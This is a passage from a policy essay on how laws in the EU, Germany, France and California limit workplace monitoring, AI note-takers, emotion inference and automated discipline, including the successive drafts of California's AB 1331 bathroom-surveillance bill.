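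Deletion can harm anyone the auditor wrongly accuses, because they may need the surrounding messages to clear themselves. A would still have its originals but might prefer to let one employee take the blame. If the auditor kept a fingerprint of each file it read, the employee could at least check whether the files A later produced were the same ones. Forethought also suggests letting people answer a finding with further evidence, and that should happen before anyone else sees the report.

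### Whistleblowers

Forethought's recommendations for preventing coups include secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers, in case other kinds of transparency fail. Leak tracing could undermine this protection, because an employee who tells a journalist about a suppressed safety test leaves similar traces to one who sells a trade secret. Both opened a document whose contents later appeared outside the company.

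If only five people knew about the test, software that lists who had access gives the company their names within minutes. The company can then leave all five out of the next sensitive project without proving which of them talked, and the other four have a reason to resent the whistleblower. Even if the software never identified anyone, employees who had heard about it might keep quiet.

A company has to keep investigating leaks, because someone who copied a powerful model could do great harm with it. Forethought itself wants strong security against insiders. But the company could allow searches of staff messages only to investigate model theft, and require approval from someone outside management who first checks whether the leak exposed wrongdoing. It could also record every search in a log that its executives can't edit, so an outside reviewer could see whether they had searched for a whistleblower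 anyway.

An AI auditor might reduce the need for whistleblowers by finding misconduct that nobody dared to report. It can't replace them, because it answers only the questions both sides agreed on, and a whistleblower may know of something nobody thought to ask about.

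## Laws on consent and on places that may not be recorded

A company can later drop its promise to limit searches of staff messages, but it cannot easily change the law. European data protection law mostly disregards an individual employee's consent, German and French law involve elected staff representatives, and some laws forbid certain recordings even with everyone's consent.

### Why European law discounts an employee's signature

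The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in guidelines from 2020 that employees probably can't refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It concluded that consent can't be the legal basis for most of what employers do with staff data.

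An employer can still show that consent was free in a particular case. The board gives the example of a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there to consent to appearing in the background, and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. It is harder to show that consent to a year-round note-taker is free, because people who refuse it have to keep typing their own notes.

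German law comes closer to recognising relief from a burden. Under section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, an employee's consent may count as freely given if it brings them a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee want the same thing. Being spared an hour of typing could qualify, but so could Firm B's offer, unless the court considers who created the typing.

An employer that can't rely on consent needs another legal basis. A contract or a legal duty sometimes provides one, but private employers often rely on their "legitimate interests". For this basis to apply, the employer must have a lawful purpose, the recording must be necessary for that purpose, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the employer's. A firm that wants minutes of its project meetings can argue that it needs a transcript to produce them, but it will struggle to justify keeping the audio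 for a year after somebody has checked the minutes. Producing minutes also doesn't require a ranking of who interrupts whom.

This test depends on what the employer does with the recording, so it protects even a worker who would sign any consent form. Its weakness is that the employer applies it first, to itself, and may never ask the people it records. Employees can object afterwards, but only if they know about the recording and are willing to complain.

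In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras over its tills for ten days after it suspected theft, partly because customers and colleagues could see the tills anyway. The court added that employees can expect far more privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, and a good deal in closed offices. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages to his fiancée and brother on a work account. The court ruled for the engineer even though the company banned personal use, because an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Meta's advice to staff not to check personal email on a work computer would therefore be a weak defence in Europe.

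Proportionality often allows an employer to make a recording but limits how the employer may use it. In Gramaxo's case, his employer's GPS receiver kept running through his weekends.

### Agreement by the group

In Germany, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An AI note-taker whose transcripts a manager could open therefore needs the council's agreement, even if the manager promises not to look. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

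In 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The works council's power thus depends largely on whether the employer can see the output. This also seemed to matter most to participants in the experiments on human and AI monitors.

The council can negotiate details that an individual could never get into a consent form, such as which data the employer may use and for how long. Enforcing them is harder. One German company agreed with its works council which employee data it could use to test the personnel software Workday, then transferred more, including salaries and home addresses. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who sued. The award confirms that the limit was binding, but few people would litigate for years over €200.

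French employers with at least 50 staff must consult an elected committee before they introduce ways of monitoring employees. The committee gives an opinion but has no veto, so the duty mainly provides time and information. It can still stop a hurried launch, as in February 2025, when a court in Nanterre suspended AI tools that a company had begun to pilot before its committee finished considering them.

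Employers in Britain have no general duty of this kind. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The government's consultation on monitoring technologies closed on 30 September 2026.

A clear advantage of group agreement over individual consent is that no single employee has to be the one who refused. But like the UPS contract, it binds members who would have chosen differently. It also leaves out many workers, since fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees work somewhere with a council.

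### What no one can sign away

California's Labor Code has long prohibited employers from recording audio or video of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms without a court order, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1331* (2025). Employers can't use such a recording for any purpose. The rule makes no exception for employees who consent, so nobody has to determine whether they consented freely.

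Connecticut and West Virginia go further and ban employers from using electronic surveillance in employee lounges, among other places. Their laws are relevant to the dispute in California, where employers treated protection for break rooms as new.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that judges the mood of a typed message is still allowed under it. The Act treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion, so a dashcam may still check whether a driver's eyelids are closing.

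The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids companies such as delivery apps to use automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data about workers' private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. The companies also may not collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work. A courier's message to a colleague about a strike is clearly protected, but a message to a customer about a gate code probably isn't. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't protect an office worker whose employer reads the team chat.

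### How a California bill shrank

Assembly Bill 1331 was introduced in February 2025. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, the first draft would have banned surveillance tools in break rooms, cafeterias and lounges. It would also have banned them in workers' homes and personal vehicles unless the monitoring was "strictly necessary". Employers would have had to turn the tools off whenever staff were off duty, including during breaks.

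Fisher Phillips raised good objections to the draft. Rest breaks in California are paid and workers don't clock out for them, so an employer often can't know when a break starts. The firm asked whether employers would have to disable GPS in a company vehicle every time the driver took a ten-minute break. It also pointed out that the definition of a surveillance tool was broad enough to include security software, and asked whether an employer would have to stop checking for intruders whenever a remote worker took a break.

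The legislature solved one of these problems by replacing the duty to turn tools off with a right for workers to leave devices behind. It could have dealt with security software by narrowing the definition, much as Senate Bill 947, another California measure, states that firewalls, antivirus programs and spam filters are not automated decision systems.

The safety objection was harder to answer. Employers use footage from break rooms to investigate theft, violence and harassment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* (2025) describes the June 2025 version, under which employers could film break rooms without sound for workers' safety, but could review the footage only if a worker who appeared in it, the police or a court asked. If somebody stole a phone from a bag in the break room while its owner was at her desk, she couldn't request the footage because she wasn't in it, and her employer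 couldn't review it on its own initiative. She would have to involve the police to find out which colleague took her phone.

By the end of August, the legislature had removed that restriction. Under it, employers could have reviewed silent footage for a theft or an assault, as long as they posted signs and used no AI. They would have lost recordings of verbal harassment, which is a real drawback. But sound from a break room would also let employers find out who is complaining about the manager or talking to a union.

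| | June 2025 | August 2025 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | No monitoring | No monitoring | No monitoring, with exceptions |
| Locker rooms, changing areas and lactation spaces | No monitoring | No monitoring | Not covered |
| Break rooms and cafeterias | Silent video for safety, reviewed only on request | No sound and no AI, with signs | Not covered |
| Off-duty hours | Right to leave devices behind, including at meals | Right to leave devices behind, except in rest periods | Not covered |

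(The older ban on audio and video still applies in locker rooms and changing rooms.)

The August version failed too. CBS News' *Your boss could be watching* reports that too few senators supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce had told a committee that it did not think employees have "the same right to privacy" in spaces they share with colleagues. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, claimed credit for getting the bill moved to the inactive file, and said the bill's limits could have made it harder to protect employees and prevent misconduct.

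The bill returned in August 2026. By then it covered only bathrooms, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, but the association still opposed it as part of a coalition. The bill passed the Senate on 31 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Workplace surveillance*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September.

### What the bathroom law adds

GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, gives the bill's final text. California already banned cameras and microphones in restrooms, so the bill mainly adds a ban on other tools, such as location trackers and devices that time people's work. Employees also gain a right to leave such devices outside, unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. On its face, this would let a police officer leave a buffering body camera at the door, since the final text omits the 2025 version's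 exemption for police agencies.

The exceptions are broad. Employees may choose to carry a device in. For identification or safety, an employer may require them to carry a badge or alarm that has no microphone, camera or built-in AI. The employer may also check a tool for "the one-time entry and exit" of a bathroom.

That last exception could undo much of the rule. The 2025 version allowed such checks only for health and safety, and prohibited employers from using them to monitor how often people went. The final text contains neither condition. If a door sensor records that a warehouse worker went in at 10:02 and came out at 10:09, the employer knows the visit took seven minutes without having monitored anything inside. After a month of these records, the employer could identify someone with a bowel disease. A court might decide that "one-time" rules this out, but the legislature removed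 wording that would have done so more clearly.

Early versions of the law also let employees sue, as the successive drafts recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) show, but only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final version. That version does not itself ban retaliation, although California's general labour law may do so.

### Discipline, emotions and layoffs

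Newsom signed AB 1331 along with three other workplace technology laws. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, after warning Newsom that the bills would affect their support for a presidential run. Most California laws take effect the following January, but SB 947, which has the widest reach, starts on 1 July 2027.

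California's SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other US state has such a ban. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored both bills.

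GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) explains that an employer may still rely primarily on the software's output if a person corroborates it, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must give a disciplined employee written notice that software was the main basis for the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of their data that the software used.

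How much this review helps depends on what the reviewer looks at. Suppose call-scoring software marks an employee down for long silences, and the employer wants to dismiss her. The transcript will show the silences and so corroborate the score, but a reviewer who listens to the calls might notice that she was waiting for a widow to stop crying. The law permits both kinds of review, and reading the transcript is much quicker.

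The law is stronger on evidence. If an employee shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records. But neither the employee nor the Labor Commissioner is likely to start a case unless they suspect that software was involved, and an employer that claims the score was only one of several factors doesn't have to send the notice.

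SB 947 also bars employers from using these systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them. It would cover software that identified likely union organisers from their messages so that managers could move them to worse shifts, but it doesn't limit the recording of those messages.

California's AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or that collect data by measuring the nervous system. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) shows no requirement that the tools use biometric data, so the ban appears to cover inferring mood from typed messages, which the EU's ban doesn't. An earlier draft also covered inferences about legally protected activity and inferences drawn from a person's gait, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

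Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. AB 1883 may help her, but the vendor could argue that its product rates how she speaks, not what she feels. The law also exempts tools used to ensure safety. The earlier draft exempted them only if they didn't infer emotions. Without that condition, a haulage company might argue that it can use a camera to look for angry drivers.

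The fourth law, SB 951, concerns layoffs. Employers already had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff at sites with 75 or more staff. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) explains that if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now state how many jobs the automation affects, which tasks the employer will automate and what type of system is responsible. A Californian whose employer had recorded her clicks to train an agent might learn from such a notice that an agent was taking over her work. The notice wouldn't have to state whether her recordings had helped train it.

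Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

### Fines

It is unclear whether these penalties deter anyone. AB 1331 allows a penalty of up to $500 for each violation but doesn't define a violation. Suppose a company uses location badges to follow 200 employees into the bathroom three times a day, 250 days a year. The maximum penalty is $500 if the scheme counts as one violation, but $75 million if each of the 150,000 visits counts separately. Early drafts set the penalty per employee for each violation, which would at least have ruled out a $500 maximum in this case.

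This is less of a problem with French fines, because the data protection authority, the CNIL, can set them in proportion to the company and the breach. In December 2023 it fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, which Amazon appealed. Amazon's scanners had flagged workers who scanned items too quickly or were inactive for ten minutes or more. A year later the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for filming staff continuously with sound, including during breaks, and for using software that took regular screenshots and treated a few minutes without typing as inactivity.

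The property company's case shows how differently the two systems treat a break room. The CNIL didn't need a law that mentioned break rooms, because continuous filming with sound was out of proportion to any purpose the company had. A general test can cover situations that no legislator thought of, but employers and staff may not know what it prohibits until the authority acts, and by then the recordings exist. California's bathroom rule is far narrower but, apart from its exceptions, anyone can understand it in advance.

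### Notice, and where the data goes

American law bans recording in a few places and otherwise relies mainly on telling people they are being monitored. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require private employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring, according to Fisher Phillips. The acknowledgement that staff sign, much like Amazon's form for delivery drivers, is evidence that they received a notice. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, quotes Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying there are "literally no rules of the road". Her claim overlooks the notice laws and the bans on recording in restrooms, but it is close to right about what employers may do with the data.

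Telling staff that they are being recorded can even reduce their legal protection. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording, and two colleagues talking quietly in an empty break room might rely on that rule. But if the employer has put up a sign about audio recording, it can argue that they no longer expected confidentiality and that the rule therefore does not apply.

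An employer can also notify workers only of the monitoring practices it knows about. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, describes an investigation by Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley. The universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

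The story doesn't say that the programs passed on screenshots or recorded conversations, which would be much worse. But even from names and email addresses, a broker can learn where somebody works, and can easily combine them with other data about that person. An employer could give its staff an honest notice about monitoring and still leave out the transfer to brokers, because the vendor hadn't made it clear to the employer either. Employees who signed the notice can't have specifically consented to a transfer nobody had described to them.

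California's general privacy law gives people the right to tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information, but this right is hard to use against a company the employee has never heard of. None of the four new laws restricts what a monitoring vendor may pass on.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1221* (2025) describes a broader bill that would have required employers to give staff 30 days' notice before introducing a surveillance tool. The notice would have covered what data the tool collects, how long the employer keeps it, which vendors can see it and whether it will affect employment decisions. Vendors could have received worker data only under a contract that prohibited them from passing it on, and they would have had to return the data and delete their copies when the contract ended.

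According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 1221*, AB 1221 failed in February 2026. The Associated Press reported the universities' findings six months later. A contract would have forced employers to ask where the data went, even though it wouldn't have stopped a vendor willing to break it. The answer would have given some employers a reason to choose another product.

### Do bans take away something workers want?

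Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, complained that the first draft of AB 1331 would deprive employees of "any right or choice to consent to surveillance". Suppose two nurses hand over their patients in the break room because it is the only quiet place on the ward, and an AI note-taker would save them each 15 minutes of typing. If recording there were banned, they would each lose those 15 minutes every shift for the sake of colleagues who may not care.

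One reply, in the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1221, is that people shouldn't have to exchange their privacy for "the opportunity of employment". This is a strong objection to Amazon's form, since drivers who refused lost their work, but a weaker one in the case of the nurses, who would keep their jobs either way and just want to go home earlier.

A better reply is that other people share the room with the nurses. If ten people share a break room and each has a 10% chance of wanting to record on a given day, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will. A rule that requires only the recorder's consent would therefore leave the room recorded most days, even though on average nine in ten people would rather not record. Requiring everyone's consent would protect the others, but they would have to refuse in front of colleagues who wanted to go home.

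Teams can also get much of the convenience without recording in the protected place. The hospital could give the nurses a small office for handovers, or the nurses could dictate a summary afterwards. This may take a few minutes longer, but it keeps their colleagues' conversations out of the recording. The bans apply to what employers do, so they needn't stop people from monitoring themselves, for instance with a wristband that reports only to its wearer.

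The objection is strongest where a ban covers a large part of the working day, because staff then lose more relief and have fewer ways to get it elsewhere. SB 947 offers a compromise for those cases by letting a union waive the law in its contract, provided that the waiver is explicit and the contract itself protects workers from management by algorithm. A break-room law could likewise ban recording unless the staff's representatives agreed to it. The nurses could then ask their union to allow handover notes if the hospital deleted the audio the same day, and a colleague who objected could vote against it without having to tell the nurses who asked.
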